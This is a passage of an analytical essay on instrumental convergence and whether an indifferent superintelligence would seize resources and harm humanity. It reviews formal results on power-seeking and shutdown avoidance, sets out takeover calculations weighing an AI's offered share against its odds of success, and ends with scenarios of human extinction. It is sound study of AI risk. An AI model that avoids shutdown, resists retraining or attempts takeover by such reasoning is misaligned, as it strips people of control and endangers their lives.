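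People might be unable to foresee a superintelligence's plans in detail and still be able to predict that it would try to stay in existence and gather resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this with a comparison to chess. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will win, even though predicting its next move would require playing as well as it does.

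The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the example of an AI that turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. Even with this harmless-sounding goal, the AI would benefit from more computers because they would let it search through possible proofs more efficiently.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds another goal, which is to stop people from building rival superintelligences. A rival might destroy the AI or force it to share the universe's resources. The AI wouldn't control when people built a rival, so it might have to act before it was ready.

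### What an AI would do with a region it did not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the informal argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. At the end, the agent adds up the value it places on the state of every region:

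U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is how much the agent values that state. The agent follows whichever plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there.

Suppose that people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, so that nothing that happens there directly raises or lowers its total. Suppose also that taking the region's resources yields more resources than it uses, just as solar panels can collect more energy than it took to make them, and that the extra resources let the agent reach a higher total in the other regions than it could without any resources from the people's region. Any plan that leaves the people's region alone is then worse than one that uses these extra resources, so every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

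A similar result covers an agent that cares a little about what happens in the people's region. It still takes the resources if using them elsewhere would gain it more than the difference in value, on its own scale, between the best and worst things that could happen in that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. In a universe of twenty 0s, ten of them in the region where people live, an agent that spares that region has to burn five of the other bits to flip the remaining five, so it finishes with five 1s. If it burns everything in the people's region instead, it can flip all ten of the other bits and finish with ten 1s.

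An agent that does value 1s in the people's region still changes the region, setting bits to 1 or burning them until at most one 0 remains. People who preferred a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it whether or not the agent valued 1s there. So an AI's concern for the place where people live would protect them only if the AI cared about the right things there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say themselves that these theorems are easy to prove, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. The agent plans perfectly and knows the consequences of everything it does. It is also the only agent that the model represents explicitly, so resistance appears only as an obstacle whose effects it can foresee. But the model does show that anyone who concludes that an indifferent AI would leave people alone must argue that people's resources would not be worth the effort of taking them.

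Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that a superintelligent AI would leave the Earth's resources alone. Every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and an average one holds about ten times that much chemical energy in plants and other living matter. They add that the much larger supplies in space wouldn't give an AI a reason to spare the Earth's, because it could take both. For the same reason, they expect such an AI to trade with people only for as long as trade brings in more than force. This reasoning holds if the AI could take the Earth's resources easily, but if people could put up a serious fight, it might do better to start with the asteroids.

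### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

The model of regions starts from an agent with a given goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead asked how many of all possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. A reward function assigns these rewards and represents the agent's goal. The value of a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed.

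They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

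In their example, an agent can move left into one room, move right into another, or shut down. It can never undo this choice. The right-hand room has two connected states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay only in the lower one and must return to it immediately after moving to the upper one. Shutdown is a single permanent state.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets the shutdown state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. From the lower state of the left-hand room, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This value is between the other two because the agent can be in a good upper state only every other step.

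These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. Someone who knew that the agent loved being shut down would give the shutdown state the most power of all. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that holds for any set of rewards, by considering every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Whenever a shuffle makes the left-hand room the better choice, swapping the rewards between matching states of the two rooms makes the right-hand room better. The reverse is not guaranteed, because the right-hand room offers everything the left-hand one does and more. So at least as many shuffles favour going right as going left.

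The result for shutdown is stronger. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, only the state it ends up in matters. It can stay for good in four states: shutdown, one in the left-hand room and two in the right-hand room. Ties aside, a random shuffle gives shutdown the highest reward of the four only a quarter of the time. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that at least three-quarters of the shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown. This share can grow as the number of possible end states increases. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

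But showing that agents would tend to avoid shutdown doesn't show that they would seize the world's resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from anyone else. Their theorems apply to perfect agents, which no real AI is, and give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, although developers try to choose good rewards.

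### Agents with random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent as facing a tree of choices and chance events in which each path ends in a final outcome, without assuming that the agent collects rewards step by step. Any plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. In the simplest sense he considers, an agent gains power if it can choose from more lotteries while keeping all the ones it had before.

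The agent is an expected-utility maximiser, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own scale. Its utility function gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1. Tarsney calls this function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric. Swapping the values of any two outcomes gives a function that is exactly as likely.
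- It is regular. Every range of possible utility functions has some chance, however small.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Together these express complete ignorance about what the agent wants, apart from the assumption that it wants something.

Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set of lotteries. Suppose one path lets it bring about outcome A or B, while another lets it bring about A, B or C. If C is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the second path. Otherwise both paths give it what it most wants, and it chooses between them at random. It therefore takes the path with more options two times out of three.

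An agent is certain to prefer the larger set if it extends the smaller one in every direction, because the agent can then always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would also give something up or take some risk to get the larger set. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving this advantage, since they help with nearly anything.

Survival also keeps an agent's options open. An agent that survives can do nothing, which leads to roughly the same future as its destruction, or it can do something else. Free information never removes options either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem. Tarsney considers the connection to resources more tenuous, because the claim that they help with every goal requires some idealisation.

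Real choices seldom have this neat form, since nearly everything an agent does closes off some possibilities. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and predict which one a random agent would choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and two paths. On the first path, it can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. On the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

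An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first path, where it is certain to be happy, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that loves one outcome and finds the rest worthless prefers the second path, because its chance of being happy there is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which path offers more useful power therefore depends on how choosy the agent is.

This problem does not arise when an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which in Tarsney's sense is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would rather be in any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-total control. If even the most powerful AIs had many rivals, and seeking power was risky and meant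 giving up other things they wanted, the same mathematics would be of little use for predicting their behaviour.

One agent's power, in this sense, doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. An indifferent AI would presumably be in this kind of conflict with the people who live on the resources it wants.

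### Whether something useful is worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that an agent would be likely to pursue certain things because they would help it achieve its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to this inference. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

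Some advocates reply that acquiring resources could have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something one doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about the AI's desires. This is right in principle, but some drawbacks hardly depend on what the AI desires. If it can plan in a second what would take a company a year, it has more time left for almost any goal it might have.

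Gallow then tests the thesis with random desires. An imaginary superintelligence, Sia, assigns each way the world could turn out a value drawn independently from the same kind of symmetrical distribution. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them involves acquiring resources.

Even so, Gallow finds three biases in how Sia would choose. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value averages good and bad results, while a certain result can be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, and Sia doesn't choose the very bad ones. Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose that it can either keep them and later pick whichever of two prizes it prefers, or change them so that it would pick the first prize. Keeping its desires leaves open two possible futures and changing them leaves one, so if the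 values of all three come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best future is one where Sia keeps its desires. Finally, Sia favours acts that allow more choices later.

None of these is a general bias towards survival, technology or resources. For example, Gallow offers Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so random desires tend to favour pulling the trigger.

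The roulette result depends on treating survival after one round and survival after two as unrelated outcomes that Sia might value quite differently. An AI that wants digits of pi would value the two outcomes almost equally and its own destruction much less, so it would take the safe option. Most goals that anyone can describe also treat similar futures similarly.

The equal odds between any two acts also don't rule out a strong tendency to gather resources first. Suppose Sia can start one of ten small projects now, or gather resources first and then choose among 990 larger ones. Any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, but 990 of the 1,000 plans begin with gathering resources. If the plans' values are independent and come from the same distribution, the best plan begins that way 99% of the time. Gallow's third bias has the same effect. When a reader of a draft argued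 that most random desires would favour gaining control early and using it later, Gallow answered that he was "not at all confident" about what they would favour in that decision, though he was confident in what he had proved.

Whether gathering resources makes more futures possible than it rules out is still disputed. Gathering energy and computing power usually does. Removing people is a harder case. They might get in an AI's way, but Gallow points out that other agents also create choices, so an AI without people might have fewer decisions left to make.

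The argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither of the two main kinds of account in the philosophical literature supports a dangerous form of convergence. On one kind, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, but this depends on what the action is compared with. If the goal is to have milk delivered soon, buying a fleet of lorries makes success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than walking to the shop would. Tarsney's approach avoids this difficulty because an expected-utility maximiser compares its available options and doesn't need a separate notion of promotion. That only helps if real AIs resemble expected-utility maximisers, which they may not.

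In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the ends it has. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer has that end, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants.

This objection works well against the idea that changing one's goals is irrational in itself. It is less reassuring about an AI deciding today whether to let its developers retrain it tomorrow. The AI still has its current goal when it decides, and if it uses that goal to compare the two futures, it will usually prefer the one in which it keeps the goal. If the objection succeeded, it would mainly mean that an AI is easier to correct. Until somebody corrected it, the AI would have as much use for resources as before.

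### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad gives the most complete version of the case against this premise. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
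- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad would find the money in a bank useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob the bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. So Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit. Goal Pursuit doesn't imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The danger depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but most of the evidence supports only Goal Realization.

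Thorstad then raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems support the wrong premise. An AI's resistance to shutdown matters a great deal if the AI is already pursuing something that would disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the AI would pursue such a thing in the first place. The formal definition of power doesn't show this either, because having more power only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

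His next objection is that the supposed threat is too easy to remove. In the earlier example of an agent with two rooms and a shutdown state, shutdown could be replaced with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers far more options than either room, so by the same theorem most shuffles of the rewards favour going there. If the theorem predicted how an AI would behave, developers could make a dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

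Thorstad has some sympathy with the natural reply that a sophisticated AI would see that all these states are much the same and would value them alike, but he points out that this reply gives up the original result's method of counting states. He is right. The number of options an agent has depends on how finely someone divides up the world, and a division is relevant only if the agent cares about the differences it marks. A power station does make a difference that matters to an AI that wants digits of pi, but that is because electricity runs the chips that compute them, and counting states adds nothing to this explanation.

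Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling itself. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most shuffles of those values would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffles would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values.

Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, or that he was lucky not to be one. Training doesn't give an AI random goals, just as his upbringing didn't give him random values. If developers train an AI reasonably well,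 most of the goals produced by such reshuffling may be ones it was never likely to have.

This is a convincing objection to using the theorems as forecasts. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it when they noted that designers try to specify good rewards, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AIs would be close to random. Tarsney also considers an AI that simply dislikes seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about the AI, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power. But developers could try to train the dislike into it, and his suggestion wouldn't apply if we knew they had.

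### What is left of the premise

The informal argument still holds as a claim that more energy, matter and computing power would nearly always be useful to an AI that wants to change the world in some lasting way. But Gallow's examples show that these resources may not be worth the effort of getting, and none of the theorems gives a probability that a trained AI would try to acquire them.

However, the indifference argument does not need to show that most possible goals favour acquiring resources, because it has already assumed that the AI gives people no weight and could overpower them. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his scruples about other people, which an indifferent AI would lack. The AI might still hold back if taking the resources would be slow, risky or expensive, but these obstacles would be smaller for an AI that could overpower everyone. Such an AI could also gain near-absolute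 power, and Tarsney finds convergence most predictive when that is possible.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result fits this case best because it doesn't rely on counting goals, so the objections about Dreamland and shuffled values don't affect it. If an AI doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, and the resources there are worth more to it than those it would use up in taking them, it will take them. Thorstad's objections then bear mainly on whether training would produce such an indifferent AI (discussed in "Why an AI's goals might give people no weight"). The premise is therefore fairly secure for an AI like the one that wants digits of pi, which could always use another power station, but much weaker for one that wants to deliver a quart of milk.

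## How much an AI would take

An AI with a use for another power station wouldn't necessarily take every power station on Earth. People could live alongside an AI that took a little, so the indifference argument holds only if an AI would take so much that people couldn't survive. This is roughly the difference between Thorstad's Goal Pursuit and his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. How much an AI would take depends on its goals, on what it would have to give up to take more, and perhaps on whether it pursues its goals as single-mindedly as the theory assumes.

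### Goals that run out and goals that don't

Some goals have no upper limit. An AI can always make one more paperclip or calculate one more digit of pi, so if it values each one as much as the last, it has a use for all the matter and energy it can reach. Making something last can require just as much. An AI that wants a single coral reef to survive for as long as possible might need very little this year, but it could always store more energy for the time after the sun burns out.

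Other goals can be completed. An AI that wanted only to deliver milk would have no use for anything else once the milk was on the doorstep. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, and so shouldn't spend time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Grace thinks that maximising tends to create an interest in controlling everything, except in agents that are easily satisfied or care only about the near future.

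An AI might well have a mixture of goals, and the insatiable ones would then matter most to how much it takes. Suppose an AI wants a hundred things, and the resources of one city would fully satisfy ninety-nine of them. The last is a weak desire for more digits of pi. Once it had the city, it would keep taking resources to calculate pi, unless the desire was too weak to justify the effort. This supports the indifference argument, because a single insatiable goal among a hundred could be enough to keep an AI taking more.

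### The Riemann hypothesis

Minsky's AI turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its goal is complete once it has a proof, but until then it can't tell how much calculation it will need. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts a larger version of the story from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

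In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without needing the resources of the solar system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on one line. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

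In his announcement, much of which appears in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a collaboration. He had the idea of combining two quite different lines of thought and found the right setting for them, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI result announced on October 6 to a proof of a more general hypothesis on November 16.

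In August Anthropic gave a more detailed account of an earlier attempt, which failed. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Altogether it produced 31 million tokens of text, enough to fill perhaps two hundred long books. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. It then wrote a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

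Minsky's AI would let nothing stop it. Claude doubted that it could make meaningful progress, and Sumner mainly contributed messages such as "keep going".

These episodes are good evidence that an AI can complete a very hard task without vast resources, provided the task has an end. They also make the thought experiment look odd, because it imagines an AI that is clever enough to take the solar system apart but can't find the proof any other way. A more capable AI should usually need fewer resources for a bounded task, because it wastes less effort on ideas that don't work.

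They are much weaker evidence of how a future agent with an unlimited goal would behave. Claude couldn't have rebuilt the solar system, so the fact that it didn't is no evidence of restraint. Proving the hypothesis was also an assignment from a person who could end the session, and there is no reason to think it was Claude's final goal. In Bostrom's story, the AI has no other goal to limit what it does.

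Many advocates found the proof alarming for a different reason. A week earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had put the likely date of a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, as thezvi reports, because he expects the same methods to make AI better at building AI. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) similarly argued that mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research. Understanding AI grants that this may be right, but says such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. These arguments are about how capable AI will become, which has no direct bearing on how much a capable AI would take.

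### What an AI would risk to get more

Suppose people offer an AI 1% of all resources for certain. It can accept, or it can attempt a takeover that gives it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Let U(R) be the value it places on having a share R of all resources, with U(0) = 0, and let p be the chance that the takeover succeeds. An expected-utility maximiser attempts the takeover if:

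p × U(1) > U(0.01)

If value is linear in resources, then U(R) = R and the condition is p > 0.01. The AI would rather take a 2% chance of everything and a 98% chance of nothing than accept the offer.

Now suppose that U(R) = R/(R + 0.001), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. A share of 0.1% is worth 0.5, a share of 1% is worth about 0.909, and everything is worth about 0.999. The AI now attempts a takeover only if p is above 0.909/0.999, or about 91%, because everything is worth only about a tenth more to it than the 1% it can have without one.

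The result depends heavily on the size of the offer:

| Share offered for certain | Success chance needed if value is linear | Success chance needed if value is R/(R + 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% |

Diminishing returns make an AI cautious only when it already has, or can safely get, most of what it wants. The AI also has to believe people will honour the deal. If it thinks there is a 90% chance they will retrain it next year and take its share back, the deal is worth only about a tenth as much to it, and about a 9% chance of success would be enough for it to attempt a takeover.

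A more serious difficulty is that the indifference argument concerns an AI that could overpower humanity. If the two AIs each had a 99% chance of doing so, both would reject the offer of 1%. Diminishing returns therefore protect people mainly from AIs that might well lose.

Even if an AI is sure to win, though, diminishing returns make other deterrents more effective. Going from 1% to everything adds only 0.09 to the value the second AI gets, so any drawback it weighs at more than 0.09, such as having to break its word, would keep it from attempting even a takeover that was certain to work. For the AI with linear values, the same drawback would have to weigh more than 0.99, about eleven times as much. An AI could dislike breaking its word this much and still be indifferent to whether people live. The section "Whether an AI would spare people because sparing them is cheap" covers how much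 it would have to give up to leave people what they need.

### Whether a modest target stays modest

Developers might try to avoid the problem by giving an AI a target that it can reach, such as making a million paperclips. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that this wouldn't be enough, because the AI could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly or that its sensors were working. If it cared about nothing else, it would use any amount of resources to reduce that doubt even slightly, so it would keep making spare paperclips and building better equipment to count them.

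The argument works for an AI that incurs no penalty for using resources, but a very small penalty can change the result. Suppose an AI's goal is a correct proof, and there is a 1% chance that its proof contains an error. Each independent checker it builds halves the chance that an error remains, so the nth checker raises the probability of success by 0.01/2ⁿ. If the penalty for building a checker is a millionth of the value of success, the AI stops after 13 checkers. If the penalty is a trillionth, which is a million times smaller, it stops after 33, only 20 more.

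Doubt isn't always so easy to reduce, because checkers can share a fault. Suppose that n units of resources leave a 0.01/n chance of error. If the AI counts each unit it uses as a loss of a millionth, it uses about 100 units, and if it counts each as a loss of a trillionth, it uses about 100,000. An AI with a modest target could therefore still take a great deal if its doubts were hard to reduce and it counted the loss from using resources as very small. But it would stop at some point, whereas Bostrom's AI would not, because he gives it no reason to economise.

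The penalty would also have to cover everything that the AI's machines used on its behalf. An AI penalized only for its own effort might write a short program that starts a self-copying factory, because that would take less effort than counting a million paperclips itself.

An AI that needs very few resources might still have a reason to get rid of people. If it wants a million paperclips to last, for example, the most likely threat to them may be a person who melts them down.

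Even an AI that cares much less about the future than the present could prefer to take over. Suppose an AI has 1% of all resources and values each year's income in proportion to its size, but counts each year as worth only a fraction γ of the year before. By giving up ten years' income, it can carry out a takeover that is certain to work and will then multiply its income by a hundred permanently. It prefers the takeover if 100 × γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which is true when γ is above about 0.63. Only an AI that discounted the future by more than about 37% a year would leave people alone. If the takeover needed just one year, that threshold would rise to 99%.

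A strict deadline would work better. An AI that cares about nothing after five o'clock today gains nothing from a conquest it would complete tomorrow. But developers want AI to do longer and longer tasks, and an AI with a deadline a year away could do much more before it expires.

Another possibility is an AI that satisfices, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. This removes the AI's motive to take everything but doesn't give it a reason to take little. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Ordering them from a factory would qualify, but so would seizing the world's steel or building another AI that maximises paperclips, and its rule gives it no reason to prefer one of these plans over another.

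An AI that stops at the first acceptable plan may well choose an ordinary one, since placing an order is more obvious than taking over the steel industry. Developers could make this more likely by having the AI consider only plans that a competent employee might suggest, or choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. Either rule would protect people more than the 95% threshold would.

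### Whether a capable agent must be a maximiser

The takeover calculation assumes an expected-utility maximiser. Some advocates think that any sufficiently capable agent will behave like one, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Arguments like this are called coherence arguments.

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader charges it a penny to swap the apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The agent has an apple again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. An expected-utility maximiser can't lose money this way, because it pays only for swaps that give it something it values more, and a series of such swaps can't lead back to the fruit it started with.

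According to Tarsney, Yudkowsky also claims that optimisation penalises sure losses like these and so eliminates the agents that suffer them. Tarsney is sceptical and cites critical assessments by the philosophers Thornley (2023) and Bales (2025).

But an agent can avoid such losses without being a maximiser. Suppose it can't decide between an apple and a concert ticket, and still can't when a penny is added to the apple, though it prefers an apple and a penny to an apple alone. A trader might get it to swap the apple and the penny for the ticket, and then the ticket for an apple alone, leaving it a penny worse off. No expected-utility maximiser has preferences like these, because if it valued the ticket and the apple equally, the extra penny would make it prefer the apple and the penny. The agent can still protect itself by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given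 up. It would then refuse the apple alone and keep the ticket.

An exploitable agent also loses nothing until somebody exploits it. Training can correct only the mistakes that lower the AI's performance during training, so circular preferences may survive indefinitely if no trader ever discovers them. An AI competing against other superintelligences would be under more pressure to remove such weaknesses than one that only helps customers with their accounts.

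Grace accepts that incoherent agents face some pressure to become more coherent, but doubts that this pressure always makes them coherent. In one example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than improvements, but says that nobody has established how strong the pressure is or how much coherence a disaster would require.

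A coherence argument, if it succeeds, shows that an AI's preferences are consistent, but not that the AI would take everything. An AI that wants only one quart of milk can be perfectly coherent. So can one that values an amount of resources R at R/(R + 0.001), which levels off as R grows. To conclude that an AI would demand enormous resources, advocates have to add a claim about what it wants.

### The case for weaker goals

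Grace argues that people may not need AIs that maximise anything. Exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent, including every person, only approximates it. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without maximising it "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum. It runs from a thermostat at one end, through a system that also controls the windows, to one near the other end that would take any worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including building a mining empire.

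A weak pseudo-agent makes some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "move north whenever you are in the hallway". It would do the job reliably, but it would never try to improve itself or buy the house next door.

Customers might prefer a weaker maximiser. They want an AI that can pursue an objective without asking about every step, but not by means they would hate. If stronger maximisers cause more unwelcome surprises, the most profitable AI will be some way short of the strongest. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI trying to make Walmart profitable might forecast demand and plan strategy without considering whether to build nanotechnology to manipulate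 shoppers' brains.

Part of this picture is out of date. In one of Grace's 2022 scenarios, demand is mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, as the image generator DALL-E does. But by 2026 companies were giving agents research tasks that would take a person hours or days. Such tasks require the persistence that MIRI emphasises, and a robot with a fixed rule for every situation couldn't do them. The most useful AIs have therefore moved along Grace's spectrum, away from fixed rules.

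That doesn't mean they have moved all the way. Finding a new way round a software fault takes resourcefulness, but an agent can be very resourceful without wanting to control more of the world. In its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude ran thousands of calculations but was also ready to give up. Grace also suggests that the spectrum may have several dimensions, in which case developers might be able to make AI systems more resourceful without making them more ambitious.

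The commercial argument is less reassuring about the most dangerous cases. Customers can avoid a harmful product only if they see the harm, and they would see none from an AI that acted modestly until it was strong enough to win. Grace concedes that companies would probably build more goal-directed AI than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the side effects. If one AI could pull far ahead of the rest, the preference for milder AI would also have to hold nearly everywhere, because a single developer who wanted something more ambitious could be enough to cause disaster.

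## How an indifferent AI could kill everyone

An AI could take most of the Earth's resources without killing everyone, just as people have taken most of the good farmland without wiping out every wild animal. To cause human extinction, it would have to leave people nowhere they could survive, or kill them deliberately. The least plausible route is the one suggested by Yudkowsky's slogan about atoms, in which an AI kills people for the material in their bodies.

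### Bodies as raw material

Eight billion people, at an average of 50 kg including children, weigh about 4 × 10^11 kg, a negligible part of the Earth's 6 × 10^24 kg. Their bodies would fit into a cube about 740 metres wide. They consist mostly of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which are plentiful in the sea. Burning them would release only about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in half a minute.

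People have hunted some animals to extinction for their bodies, but an AI could get everything in a human body more easily from somewhere else. Sailors in the North Pacific had few other sources of fresh meat when they hunted Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee. Europeans first learned of the animal in 1741, and hunters had eaten the last of them by about 1768.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) treats the slogan as an extreme case, in which an AI is so insatiable that it might take even the resources in people's bodies. Such an AI would be dismantling the planet, and people would die of hunger or heat long before it needed the carbon in their bodies.

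### Farmland and air

An AI might use farmland for solar power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this kills nearly everyone, although nobody set out to kill anyone. Robots take over almost all paid work, gain legal rights, and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. In more and more regions, covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming them. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines builds up in some places. Agriculture is eventually abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects.

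In one scenario, people lose political and economic power before they lose their food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and governments as AI replaces human labour and thought. The indifference argument usually assumes a more abrupt takeover, but people could lose their farmland either way.

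The machines would also have to use a huge amount of energy before they competed seriously for land. If solar panels turned a quarter of the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere above them into electricity, an area about the size of the United Kingdom could match humanity's present energy use. An industry that used 600 times as much energy would need about 600 such areas, which is nearly all the land on Earth. Clouds and the atmosphere block some of the light, so the real areas would be larger. An AI could therefore leave farming almost untouched if its energy needs stayed modest, but not if they kept doubling.

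Losing most farmland would kill most people, but some could survive for a long time on fish, stored food or crops grown indoors. To cause extinction, the AI would have to take or ruin those sources too. Air is harder to use up, because the atmosphere contains enough oxygen for eight billion people to breathe for more than a hundred thousand years. An AI would have to consume the oxygen or poison the air on an industrial scale.

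### Waste heat

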